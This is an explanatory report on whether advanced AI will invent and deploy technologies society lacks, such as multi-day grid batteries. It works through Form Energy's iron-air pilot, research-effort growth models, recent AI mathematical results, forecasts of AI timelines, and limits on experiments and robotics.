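# Whether advanced AI will supply technologies society lacks, and how far to plan on it

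## What exactly is being claimed, and what does it mean to rely on it?

Many people who build or study artificial intelligence (AI) expect it to invent things society needs but lacks, such as cheap energy storage, better materials, new medicines and clean power. Critics answer that experiments, construction and politics often hold invention back, and that counting on future inventions gives people an excuse not to act now. Both sides are arguing about a technological promise, a claim about a future technology that shapes decisions before the technology exists. Such promises are much older than AI. This one is hard to judge partly because "AI will solve it" can mean several things, some close to certain and others quite doubtful. It helps to follow one need from the first idea to working equipment.

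### From an idea to a battery on the grid

Wind turbines produce less power when the air is still, and solar panels produce less when it is cloudy. Batteries can fill the gap, but few of the large lithium-ion batteries in industrial use can store energy for longer than four to six hours, according to *MIT Technology Review Reports on Form Energy's Iron-Air Batteries for Long-Duration Storage* (2026). A grid that runs mostly on wind and sun also has to get through a still, cloudy week. The California Energy Commission (2025) wants multi-day storage for such weeks, extreme weather and wildfires, and cites an earlier finding that nobody was yet selling a clean technology that could provide it.

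According to the MIT Energy Initiative, Marco Ferrara, Jessika Trancik and colleagues at MIT modelled four representative places in the United States. They concluded that storage lasting several days and costing less than about $20 per kilowatt-hour of capacity would let wind and solar supply steady power at a competitive price, at least where wind and sun are plentiful. Lithium-ion storage cost roughly ten times that.

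So the need had been quantified before anyone had a battery to meet it. Ferrara, the materials scientist Yet-Ming Chiang and three others founded a company, Form Energy, in 2017 to find one. They first looked at sulfur, which is cheap, but ran into technical problems and settled on iron. An iron-air battery takes in oxygen and turns iron to rust as it discharges, and an electric current turns the rust back into iron. Researchers had first studied such batteries in the 1960s, about fifty years before a use for them arose, and found them too heavy for vehicles, but the weight does not matter for a battery that sits on the ground.

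Invention turns an idea into the first working version or proven design of a technology. Deployment is producing, approving, building and adopting it widely enough to meet the need. Form Energy has a battery that can store power for 100 hours. It is less clear whether the company has invented what the MIT model required, because $20 is still its target and it declined to tell MIT Technology Review what its batteries cost now.

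Deployment has been slow. In 2020 the company agreed to build a first system with Great River Energy, a Minnesota electricity cooperative (Great River Energy, *Cambridge Energy Storage Project*). The system is small, supplying 1.5 megawatts for 100 hours, or 150 megawatt-hours. The cooperative first expected it to be running at the end of 2023 (Great River Energy, *Battery project includes Minnesota flair*), but by February 2023 the plan was to install it in 2024 (MPR News, *‘Rusty’ batteries could hold key to Minnesota's carbon-free power future*, 2023). Work on the site began in August 2024, with operation due in late 2025 and then several years of evaluation (Energy-Storage.News, *Iron-air ‘multi-day’ energy storage startup Form Energy breaks ground*). In October 2026 the expected start was 2027.

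This does not mean the battery has failed. Form Energy has raised over $2 billion in equity and has orders for about 80 gigawatt-hours, according to *Iron-air US LDES startup Form Energy secures US$750 million Series G financing* (Bonner, 2026). The largest order, 30 gigawatt-hours, will back up wind and solar power for a Google data center in Minnesota. But the company's factory is due to reach an output of 500 megawatts a year only at the end of 2028, according to *Google is building a bevy of renewable energy in Minnesota* (Blum, 2026). With 100 hours of storage, that is 50 gigawatt-hours a year, so the existing orders would take more than a year and a half at full speed. The nonprofit Long Duration Energy Storage Council estimates the world market at 80 to 140 terawatt-hours by 2040. Even the low figure equals 1,600 years of that factory's output. Other factories and technologies would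 supply part of this, but the comparison gives some idea of what "widely enough to meet the need" involves.

Buyers take time too. Ferrara told the MIT Energy Initiative that utilities have not typically planned for storage lasting several days, and the company's chief executive, Mateo Jaramillo, told Blum that "the market would take as long to develop as the technology." A young company's costs fall as orders grow, but buyers often wait until a rule or a tax credit gives them a reason to switch, and the International Energy Agency (IEA) points out that a start-up funded by venture capital cannot wait years for that.

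### Four claims

A person who says that AI will solve the storage problem might be making any of these claims:

1. AI will help with research.
2. AI will invent a given technology, such as a multi-day battery at $20 per kilowatt-hour.
3. AI will invent it by a given date.
4. The technology will be deployed in time to meet the need.

The claim that AI will help with research is easy to satisfy, since a program that saves a chemist a week of reading is enough. The claim that AI will invent a missing technology requires more. Someone must end up with, for example, a battery that works at the right price, and AI must have done the decisive part. If the claim includes a date, it can be false even if the battery eventually arrives. The claim that the technology will be deployed in time also depends on factories, permits, finance and customers, and on whether the need has a deadline.

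A plan that relies on a technology needs it deployed on time. A grid operator who has to keep the lights on in the winter of 2035 can't use a design that has been proven but not built by then. Suppose an AI had given Chiang's team the complete iron-air cell on the day they founded the company. That would have saved them the search for a chemistry, but most of the wait since 2020 would probably have remained. AI could also have shortened some of the engineering done in that time.

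Lithium-ion batteries had a longer version of the same history. Research on them began after the oil crisis of 1973–74, and a central aim was to run cars on something other than oil. IEA's *The rise of lithium-ion batteries* (2026) dates the patent on the first pre-commercial prototype to 1986 and the first product to 1991. The early customers were makers of portable electronics, who needed a light battery and could afford an expensive one. The Nissan Leaf, released in 2010, was the first electric car to sell more than 100,000 units. In 1975, a transport ministry could have correctly predicted that researchers would invent a much better battery and still have gone badly wrong by planning on it for the 1980s.

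Uncertainty also compounds down the list. Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that there is a 90% chance AI ever invents the $20 battery, a 60% chance that it does so by 2032 if it does so at all, and a 50% chance that enough of the batteries are running by 2040 if they are invented by 2032. The chance of all three is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 27%. Someone could therefore be almost sure of the invention and still consistently expect the plan to fail.

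This sum leaves out other technologies that could meet the same need. A grid operator can use any suitable battery, whoever invents it and whether or not it contains iron. Proctor (2026), in *Noon Energy Deploys Commercial-Scale, 100-Plus-Hour Energy Storage System*, reported in December that Noon Energy, a California company, had completed a second demonstration of a different system that stores power for more than 100 hours. Lithium-ion has also kept getting cheaper. pv magazine (2026) put the average price of four-hour storage at just under $80 per kilowatt-hour in April, which is four times Form Energy's target rather than ten. The odds that some technology meets the need are therefore better than the odds that one particular AI invention does. A plan that can use any of several technologies is safer than a plan built around one, whether or not AI is involved.

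Most of the evidence about AI concerns research help and invention, largely because those results appear sooner. A laboratory can report within months that a model sped up a calculation or proposed a material that turned out to work. It takes years to see whether a technology is deployed in time, and the most capable AI systems are too new to have much of a record. Evidence about deployment comes largely from older technologies like these batteries. It is useful for understanding factories and regulators, but it cannot establish how much faster both might move with much better AI.

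### Advanced AI and current AI

The boldest claims are about advanced AI rather than the systems people use today. Advanced AI here means AI that matches or exceeds top human experts at nearly all intellectual work, including research. Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, defines "powerful AI" similarly, as smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields and able to carry out tasks lasting weeks without supervision.

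Current AI beats most experts at some of this work, particularly in mathematics and programming, but not at nearly all of it. In January 2026 Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, thought that powerful AI might be as little as one to two years away, according to Fortune (2026). Even if he is right and the gap is short, it affects how to read the evidence. A disappointing result from current AI does not show that advanced AI would fail at the same task. A good result shows that some research can go faster, but not that a machine could run a whole research programme. Anyone arguing from today's results to a deployed technology has to cross two gaps, from current to advanced AI and from invention to deployment, and progress on one does not necessarily close the other.

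### Deferral, reliance and hedges

Deferral means doing little or nothing about a present problem because someone expects a later technology to solve it. For example, a utility defers if it does not prepare for windless weeks in 2026 because it expects $20 batteries in the 2030s.

A plan's reliance on a technology is the degree to which the plan would fail if the technology did not arrive on time. In the IEA's scenario for bringing the energy sector to net-zero carbon dioxide emissions by 2050, about 35% of the reductions in that year come from technologies still in development. If none of them reached the market, the scenario would miss its goal by a wide margin, but most of the reductions would still occur.

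Relying on a future technology and deferring action because of it often go together, but they are different. The IEA scenario relies on unfinished technology without using it as a reason to put off the other 65%. A household that waits a year to buy a battery because it expects a better model is deferring without relying on that model, since it loses very little if the model never comes.

A hedge is an action taken now that limits the loss if the expected technology is late or never comes. Great River Energy's battery pilot stands next to two natural gas plants that the cooperative owns, according to Canary Media's *Minnesota utility co-op sees big battery as piece of grid reliability puzzle*. Keeping those plants working is a hedge, because the cooperative can still generate power on a windless evening even though the battery has been delayed by at least three years. Hedges have drawbacks,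 which in this case are upkeep and the carbon emitted whenever the plants run.

### Forecasts and plans

A forecast of how likely AI is to supply a missing technology is only one input to a plan, which also has to cover what to do if the technology doesn't arrive. People often treat the forecast as the whole plan, so anyone who wants a backup sounds like a pessimist about AI.

Suppose an optimistic forecaster gives cheap multi-day storage an 80% chance of being in wide use by 2040. A region with no backup would lose $100 million if the storage failed to arrive, but for $5 million it could buy a hedge that cuts the loss to $40 million. Without the hedge, its expected loss is 20% of $100 million, or $20 million. With the hedge, it is $5 million plus 20% of $40 million, or $13 million. The region should therefore buy the hedge even if it accepts the optimistic forecast, and should still buy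 it if the forecast rises to 90%. The hedge stops paying for itself on average only above about 92%, and a region that could not survive a $100 million loss might want it even then.

By the same reasoning, someone who doubts that iron-air batteries will ever reach $20 could still support the Minnesota pilot, because it is small, the gas plants are next door, and several years of measurements would be useful either way.

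In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) combine a bold forecast with cautious planning. They think advanced AI will probably drive a century's worth of technological development in less than a decade, and they want more preparation now because they expect so much change. They argue that people cannot leave every problem to later AI systems, since some problems will arrive before the AI that could solve them and some solutions are only possible if work on them starts early.

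### Where people disagree

One position is that AI will lead to rapid invention in many fields. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has written of a future in which "nearly-limitless intelligence and abundant energy" make it possible to fix the climate and found a space colony. On this view, a shortage of skilled thinking is the main limit on technology, and AI will soon end that shortage.

Others expect invention to be fast only where ideas can be tested quickly. AI can try many ideas quickly when a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics or software, but not when each test needs a new machine, a patient or several winters of operation on the power grid. Optimists accept much of this. MacAskill and Moorhouse, for example, expect smaller gains in particle physics and drug development than in computer science. The two sides disagree about how many of the technologies that society lacks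 are slow to test, and whether better simulations and robots could speed up the testing.

The remaining position is about planning and is compatible with either of the others. It holds that counting on AI inventions is unwise whatever the odds, at least for a problem that is already doing damage. A February 2025 Project Syndicate commentary made a similar argument in response to Altman and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, who would "rather bet on AI solving the problem than constraining it." The commentary grants that AI could speed up research, but objects that many of the technologies needed for net-zero emissions already exist and that conflicting political and financial interests stand in the way of using them. The same interests would stand in the way of using a breakthrough in fusion or solar cells.

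## Why might very capable AI invent missing technologies quickly?

The case for rapid invention comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. Research effort drives invention. Other things being equal, more skilled people working on a problem solve it sooner.
2. Advanced AI can do research.
3. Anyone with enough computer chips can copy an AI researcher, so AI research effort can grow far faster than the number of human researchers.
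4. So decades of technological progress could fit into a few years.

It takes about 25 years to raise and train a chemist, who can then work on one problem at a time. A company that has trained an AI chemist can run as many copies as its chips allow, and can add more by buying chips or finding a way to run the model more efficiently.

Most people agree that more research effort helps, but they disagree about how much it helps once there is already a great deal of it. A thousand times as many chemists would surely not invent a thousand times as many new batteries. To address this question, Amodei looks at how biologists have made their discoveries, while MacAskill and Moorhouse use a model of economic growth.

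### Amodei's compressed century

In economics, the marginal return to something is what one more unit of it adds when everything else is held fixed. An air force with more pilots than planes, for example, gains little from another pilot. Amodei proposes asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much being smarter helps with a given task, and how soon. He accepts that being smarter sometimes doesn't help much, for instance when experiments are slow or data is missing.

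In biology he thinks the answer is "a lot", because a small number of discoveries account for much of the progress. He has in mind tools and techniques such as genome sequencing, mRNA vaccines and CRISPR, a method of editing genes. By his estimate biologists make about one discovery of this size a year, and together these drive more than half of all progress in the field. He thinks that many more talented researchers could make them at least ten times as often, for four reasons:

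- The same few people often make several of them, which suggests skill more than luck.
- Many could have come earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes.
- Successful projects have often been small and scrappy, so money was not the main ingredient.
- Most of the discoveries don't depend on each other, so researchers could pursue many at once.

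A tenfold speed-up would fit the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years. Amodei calls this the "compressed 21st century", and expects it to include treatments for nearly all infectious diseases, the end of most cancer and perhaps a human lifespan of 150 years. The AI he describes does all of a biologist's job, including designing experiments and directing the people or robots that run them. He doubts the speed-up could reach a hundredfold, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others and many things have to go right the first time.

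The CRISPR example is weaker evidence than it looks. Biologists in 1990 knew of many odd features of bacteria, and this one stands out only in hindsight. A smarter researcher might have picked it out, or might have had to test hundreds of others as well. Scientists who make one big discovery also tend to get better laboratories and more money, which would help explain why they make another. The tenfold figure is an experienced biologist's guess rather than a measurement, though it may still be about right.

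Some readers think the guess is too low. In *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a discussion of the essay on the forum LessWrong, one critic objects that Amodei gives no reason for AI to stop at about the level of the best humans when it could become far smarter and more numerous. Amodei answers in a footnote that AI will probably help build better AI, but that this will matter less than people imagine because intelligence has diminishing returns.

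Forecasters who study AI expect less. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria killed about 2.5 million people in 2023. The institute's expert panel forecast that the three diseases would kill 500,000 people in 2050 if AI progress is rapid and 1.65 million if it is slow. The experts therefore think rapid AI progress could save over a million lives a year, but that these diseases will still kill people long after Amodei's compressed century should have ended. The two forecasts can both be right, because Amodei is predicting that treatments will exist, while the number of deaths also depends on clinics, money and whether patients get the treatments.

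### How fast AI research effort could grow

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse measure AI research effort by the number of human researchers, working remotely, who could make the same contribution. By their early 2025 figures, the cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year, and the computing power available to run models was growing about 2.5-fold a year. Together, these trends allow the number of AI workers to grow about 25-fold each year.

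The number of human researchers grows by about 4% a year. The claim that AI effort is growing 600 times faster is based on it growing 25-fold a year, which is an increase of 2,400%.

Total research effort is not necessarily growing at that rate now. As long as AI contributes very little, even very fast growth in its contribution hardly changes the total. But this can change abruptly. If AI research effort starts at a thousandth of human effort and grows 25-fold a year, it reaches 2.5% of human effort after one year, about 60% after two and more than 15 times human effort after three.

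For their 25-fold figure, MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that the trends last until AI effort matches human effort, that a constant share of computing power goes to research, and that each extra copy of a model contributes as much as the one before. The last assumption is the most generous. However, they leave out the gains from making the models smarter instead of more numerous, which would raise the figure.

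One analysis gives a conservative and an aggressive scenario for the decade after AI matches human research effort. In the conservative scenario, AI companies can no longer get enough electric power for larger training runs.

| Yearly growth | Conservative | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for training | none | 2x |
| Efficiency of AI software | 2.5x | 5x |
| Computing power for running models | 2x | 2.5x |
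| AI research effort | 5x | 25x |
| Human researchers | 1.04x | 1.04x |
| AI research effort after ten years | about 10 million times as much | about 100 trillion times as much |

The aggressive scenario also includes a feedback loop, in which AI improves AI software and the better software makes further improvements. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that such a loop is about as likely to speed up progress as to fizzle out.

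### The research equation

Ten million times the effort would not give ten million times the progress. Economists who study growth often relate the two with this equation:

rate of progress = constant × R^λ × A^(−β)

R is research effort and A is the stock of knowledge. The rate of progress is A's annual percentage growth. Economists can't count ideas, so they measure A by productivity, meaning how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and equipment.

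The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort. If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would make progress twice as fast. If it is below 1, they make progress less than twice as fast, for example because two teams unknowingly do the same experiment. The exponent β (beta) accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Researchers tend to find the easy ideas first, so each further percentage point of progress takes more work than the last. The larger β is, the faster the required work grows.

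Suppose λ is 0.5 and research effort suddenly rises a hundredfold. The square root of 100 is 10, so progress is at first ten times as fast. If knowledge normally grows 1.25% a year, it grows 12.5% a year instead. But the easier ideas run out as knowledge grows. With β at 1.6, a value that roughly fits the historical record when λ is 0.5, the stock of knowledge doubles in about ten years. By then A^(−β) has fallen to a third of its original value, so progress is about 3.3 times its normal speed. If effort stays at the new level, progress returns to normal speed after about 45 years.

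Even so, the first ten years would produce roughly 55 years' worth of ordinary progress. To maintain the tenfold speed, effort would have to keep growing by about 40% a year. No country can expand its supply of scientists that fast for long, but 40% is far below the fivefold yearly growth in the conservative AI scenario.

The best-known evidence that ideas are getting harder to find comes from the economist Nicholas Bloom and co-authors. According to MacAskill and Moorhouse's summary, the effective number of researchers rose about twentyfold between 1930 and 2020, while the rate of progress stayed roughly constant. The average researcher in 2020 therefore added about a twentieth as much to the growth rate as the average researcher in 1930. Bloom and co-authors estimate β at 3.1 if there is no duplicated effort, or 2.4 if λ is 0.75.

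A sceptic can point out that research has been yielding less and less for the same effort. An optimist can reply that more effort did keep progress going, and that AI could supply the further increases that humans can't. The world's population grows only about 1% a year. If the number of researchers grew no faster, the same equation implies that progress would eventually slow to about a quarter of its usual rate.

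Newer estimates are somewhat more favorable to AI. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), as MacAskill and Moorhouse report, attribute about half of the apparent duplication to a fall in researchers' average ability as the profession grows, because the most able people become researchers first. Copies of an AI model would not get worse in this way, which suggests a λ closer to 1. But they might still duplicate each other's work, since a million copies of one model are probably more likely than a million people to have the same idea.

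Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho found that doubling research effort on software generally more than doubles its performance or efficiency. For the whole economy, Bloom's figures imply that doubling research effort eventually leaves productivity only about 24% higher than it would otherwise be. So the evidence for a self-sustaining loop is much better for AI improving its own software than for AI improving batteries.

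### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse set λ at 0.75 and β at 2.4, and ask how much effort it would take to get a hundred years of ordinary progress in ten. Effort would have to jump about 21-fold to bring progress up to ten times its usual speed, then grow 40% a year to keep it there, reaching about 620 times the original effort by the end of the decade. In their conservative scenario, effort rises 10-million-fold, which would give more than 300 years of progress.

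Research also needs equipment and people to run experiments, so they make a second calculation in which thinking supplies 70% of the input to research and physical work and equipment supply 30%. The 70% is roughly the share of research spending that goes on labour. If the physical part does not grow at all, the thinking part has to grow about 43% faster to make up for it. To be safe they raise the requirement to a 10,000-fold increase in effort, which is still a thousand times less than the conservative scenario supplies. (A later sentence in the paper puts the conservative increase at ten billion-fold, which doesn't match the paper's own table, but the argument works with the smaller number.)

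With that much room to spare, the exact values of λ and β hardly matter, but the shape of the equation matters a great deal. With R^λ, every doubling of effort speeds up progress by the same percentage. But AI researchers might finish all the work they can do in parallel and then have little to do except wait for experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider this in a footnote, where they follow a suggestion from Phil Trammell and replace R^λ with a logarithm, so that each doubling of effort adds a fixed amount to the rate of progress. Ten million times the effort then makes progress only about 13 times as fast, even before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. They concede that this makes the case for a century of progress in a decade unclear.

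The growth model seems to depend mainly on what would happen if research effort rose ten-million-fold. The historical record covers a rise of only about twentyfold, which isn't enough to settle the question. Anyone who is confident in either direction is relying on a view about how research works, not on the data.

The authors also expect the speed-up to be very uneven, with the largest gains in fields that advance by reasoning or simulation and smaller gains where experiments are slow or expensive. They add that the world could have a century of progress on average even if medicine and particle physics stood still.

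That is reasonable as a claim about the average, but a century of progress, measured by productivity, could bring excellent software without the $20 battery a grid operator is waiting for. MacAskill and Moorhouse also give reasons to expect gains in experimental fields. AI could reanalyse old data, replace some experiments with simulations, and put the equivalent of millions of years of human thought into choosing the most informative experiments.

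They also expect AI and robots to speed up construction. Suppose an automated factory can build another factory in two years, and three-quarters of the factories are doing so. The number of factories then doubles about every two and a half years. This would help with deployment as well as invention, but it requires robots that can do nearly all the factory work people do today.

### What current AI has invented

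AI would have to be able to do research to invent technologies quickly, and until recently most of the evidence concerned AI as a tool for human scientists. *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* (Bianchini, Geuna and Shermatov, 2025) analysed more than five million publications from 2000 to 2024. It estimated that papers using both AI and supercomputers had a 16% chance of introducing a term that later researchers adopted, compared with about 5% for papers using neither. But stronger research groups may have started using the new tools earlier, so this doesn't show that AI caused the difference.

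The mathematical results of 2026 are much better evidence, because AI did the decisive part. In *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False*, Kalai (2026) reports that OpenAI released an AI-written solution to a famous problem in linear programming on November 24. Linear programming finds the best plan when costs and limits are simple sums, such as the cheapest mix of power plants that meets demand. Existing methods always finished in a reasonable time, but the number of steps could grow with the number of digits in the problem's data. The new algorithm is "strongly polynomial", meaning that the number of steps stays within a reasonable limit however many digits there are. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, counts finding such an algorithm as one of the two big open problems in optimization. An algorithm is a proven design for doing something useful,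 so it counts as an invention in the sense used here.

OpenAI solved the other problem on the same day by disproving a conjecture about how many steps it can take to walk along the edges of a many-sided shape from one corner to another. Huiberts had not looked at the proof but believed it because Lean, a program that checks proofs line by line, had certified it. She also thinks the result has limited practical relevance. The number of dimensions of even the smallest shape in the construction is about 10^19 digits long, and working software doesn't move strictly from corner to corner.

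Another result from July is even easier to check. The Jacobian conjecture is about formulas that turn one set of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. The conjecture was that if one can undo such formulas near every point, one can undo them everywhere. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* describes how Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample he had found with the company's Claude Fable model. It consists of three formulas in three variables that send three different points to the same place, so one cannot work back from the result to the starting point.

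A student can confirm that last part by putting in the numbers. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, checked the whole counterexample by computer in an entry dated the day of the announcement. Finding the counterexample was harder. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) points out in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that more than a thousand terms have to cancel, far more than there are coefficients to adjust, so a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it.

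These results support the second premise quite strongly. Experts had tried for years to solve all three problems and failed, so the AI systems can't have copied an existing answer. There are many other examples. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science alone that an internal OpenAI model had produced by early October, including faster ways to multiply matrices and large integers.

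AI's results in mathematics and algorithms provide very little evidence about how quickly it could invent physical technologies. Thinking is nearly all of the work in mathematics, so greater intelligence should help about as much there as in any field. Someone with a promising idea for an iron electrode still has to make it, put it in a cell, and charge and discharge it for months to see whether it wears out. A very good chemist needs fewer attempts, but even the right design has to be tested this way, whereas some mathematical answers can be checked by substituting three numbers. A new algorithm is also unusually easy to deploy, because people can download it.

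### When might advanced AI arrive?

Current forecasts for very capable AI differ by more than twenty years. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025, has one of the earliest. In November 2026, its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. The term means roughly an AI so good at AI research that a company would rather keep it than a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. The update also gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks, which is close to what this report calls advanced AI, will arrive before 2028.

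Lifland and colleagues' main evidence was an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. METR thought Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues infer that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast, a speed-up they had expected to come much later. One estimate is limited support for that conclusion, particularly as METR would not have been surprised by an overall figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

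The group had also been too optimistic before. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in their scenario. They later raised that figure to about 75%.

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel is much more sceptical. Its median forecast for artificial general intelligence is 2050, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The panel's definition is somewhat less demanding than that of advanced AI. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) describes it as AI that outperforms the top tenth of experts on 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of a human. The panel answered in April and May 2026, before the mathematics results described above and METR's estimate, so some members might now give an earlier date.

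Recent experience also counts against the sceptics. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. He found that superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, while the heads of AI companies had been only a little too optimistic. This is a reason to move the 2050 date earlier, though people who underestimate the next 18 months may still be right about how long the last and hardest abilities will take.

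A plan that relies on AI to invent a technology has to allow time for the invention after advanced AI arrives. If advanced AI arrives at the start of 2028 and Amodei's estimate of 5 to 10 years applies to energy as well as biology, the inventions would come between 2033 and 2038. If it arrives in 2050, they would come between 2055 and 2060. A utility that needs multi-day storage in 2040 might have a design in time under the first forecast, though perhaps not enough factories to build it. Under the second, it would have to manage without a design for at least fifteen years.

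## What could slow invention even if AI is very capable?

Even Amodei, who expects AI to make biology progress ten times as fast, names five things that would still limit progress if intelligence were plentiful: the speed of the outside world, missing data, intrinsic complexity, human constraints and physical law.

### Five limits

Experiments can go only as fast as the cells, animals and machines they rely on. Growing a colony of bacteria can take days, and experiments on people often take years. These waits add up when each experiment depends on the result of the one before. Amodei therefore thinks that a large project, such as curing a cancer, may take a minimum amount of time that greater intelligence can't reduce.

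Sometimes the data needed for progress doesn't exist. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them. Amodei thinks a superintelligent physicist with the same data might not do much better, except by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

Other systems are too complex to predict. Three stars orbiting one another are a standard example of chaos, in which a tiny error in the initial measurement grows until the forecast is useless. If a forecast's error doubles every day, measuring the starting point a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only ten days, because ten doublings multiply the error by about a thousand.

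Laws, habits and governments could also slow invention. An AI that respects the law has to wait for permits, as people do. Amodei's examples are nuclear power, supersonic flight and even elevators, which all work but have had less effect than they could because of regulation or misplaced fears. In medicine, clinical trials are the obvious example.

Physical law is the strictest limit. Turning ore into metal takes a minimum amount of energy, and the best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice that minimum, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4 Cheap Power*, an analysis by Damon Binder of the grantmaker Coefficient Giving. Decades of engineering have barely changed that ratio, and no AI could cut the energy to a tenth of what these plants use now. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), also warns that superintelligence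 would not be omnipotent and that nobody can be certain it would cure ageing or restore the climate.

Amodei expects AI to get around many of the other limits eventually, for example by finding a test on cells in a dish to replace one on live animals. These limits would mostly delay invention, so the length of the delay matters.

### The arithmetic of a bottleneck

A bottleneck sets the pace of a whole process however fast the other steps become. Suppose a research programme takes one unit of time, and AI makes a share f of the work s times as fast. The rest of the work still takes 1 − f. The part that AI speeds up used to take f and now takes f/s. Dividing the old time by the new time gives

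speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Programmers know this as Amdahl's law, and use it to work out how much a program gains from extra processors.

A ten-year programme might involve six years of thinking and four years of experiments, so that f, the fraction of time spent thinking, is 0.6. If AI does the thinking a hundred times as fast, the six years shrink to about three weeks. The experiments still take four years, so the programme takes 4.06 years and is about 2.5 times as fast. An infinitely fast AI would save only about three more weeks.

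Under this formula, Amodei's tenfold speed-up requires f to be at least 0.9, because the overall speed-up can't exceed 1/(1 − f) even if s is infinite. AI would have to speed up at least nine-tenths of the work, which in an experimental field includes the experiments as well as the thinking.

### Can AI shorten the experiments?

Suppose the four years of experiments consist of eight six-month rounds, and researchers use the results of each round to plan the next. People spend a quarter of that time preparing and handling samples, and the rest waiting. The table shows what happens if the thinking is a hundred times as fast and the experiments change too.

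| Change to the experiments | Time for experiments | Whole programme | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 years | 4.06 years | 2.5x |
| Robots handle samples ten times as fast | 3.1 years | 3.16 years | 3.2x |
| Half as many rounds | 2 years | 2.06 years | 4.9x |
| Each round takes a quarter as long | 1 year | 1.06 years | 9.4x |
| Half as many rounds, each a quarter as long | 6 months | about 6.7 months | 18x |

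AI could reduce the number of rounds of testing by choosing better experiments. This seems likely to help most where researchers now rely on trial and error, though the final design still has to pass at least one test.

Laboratories could also run more experiments in parallel. If they ran all eight rounds at once, the experiments would take six months, but they could not use the results of one round to plan the next. Running many separate programmes at once, as Amodei suggests for biology, is easier. That produces more inventions a year, but each one takes just as long, so a utility waiting for one particular battery would not get it sooner.

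Better instruments could make each test shorter. Engineers already age batteries faster by running them hot. But a short test is useful only if it predicts the result of the long one, and engineers can check that only by running some long tests.

One commenter in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* thinks human-like robots could run real-world experiments at least ten times as fast as AI working through people. In this example, that speedup would apply to the handling but not the waiting, so the whole programme would speed up much less.

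Together, the replies are strong. The four years in the example reflect how people run experiments now, and AI could change that. But it would be harder to avoid the shortest test that would convince a buyer. Great River Energy plans to evaluate its iron-air battery for several years, and might want to do so even if an AI had designed it.

### How far robots have come

In November 2026 Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5, a model that turns images and instructions into movements. In a trial on working production lines at Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany, humanoid robots picked metal brackets out of bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed. 凤凰网 reported in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) that the robots succeeded 96% of the time. Google did not disclose how many attempts they made or how fast the line ran, so the robots are hard to compare with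 the people who normally do this job.

One failure in 25 may be tolerable when a person is nearby to pick up a dropped bracket, but it is a bigger problem in long experiments. A robot that succeeded at each step 96% of the time would complete a ten-step experiment without a mistake only about two-thirds of the time. Google also tested the model in the laboratory on more than 200 tasks, including moving liquids with a pipette, and reported success rates 30% to 100% higher than before, depending on the type of task.

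Binder notes in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that general-purpose language models already run robot arms, fly drones and program robot dogs, and that hobbyists have wired them into homemade robots.

Specialised machines are already useful outdoors. Future Timeline (2026) describes solar-installation robots that let a crew put up to 24 panels in place per person per hour, nearly double the usual rate in the region.

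Binder argues that hardware was never the main problem. People have used remote-controlled machines to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, so machines can do skilled physical work if something competent controls them. An AI that can do every remote job should be able to control them. Binder also expects the machines to be cheap. A $30,000 robot that replaces a $30-an-hour worker pays for itself after 1,000 hours, or six weeks of working around the clock.

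That sum leaves out repairs and assumes the robot works as well as the person, which no robot yet does across a whole job. The argument about control is more convincing for advanced AI than for current AI.

AI might not need robots at first, because it could direct people. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* describes this as a first stage, before fully automated factories. It estimates that workers could be twice as productive with AI guidance, that better-run organisations could triple output, and that twice as many people might do manual work. Together, these changes would raise physical output about tenfold, though the estimates are very uncertain.

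### The last tasks to automate

Even with good robots, people would still do some of the work, and economists disagree about how much these remaining tasks, which they call weak links, would slow everything else. The economist Charles Jones points out in *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) that a desktop computer is about 100 million times as powerful as the best computers of the early 1970s, yet its owner is not 100 million times as productive.

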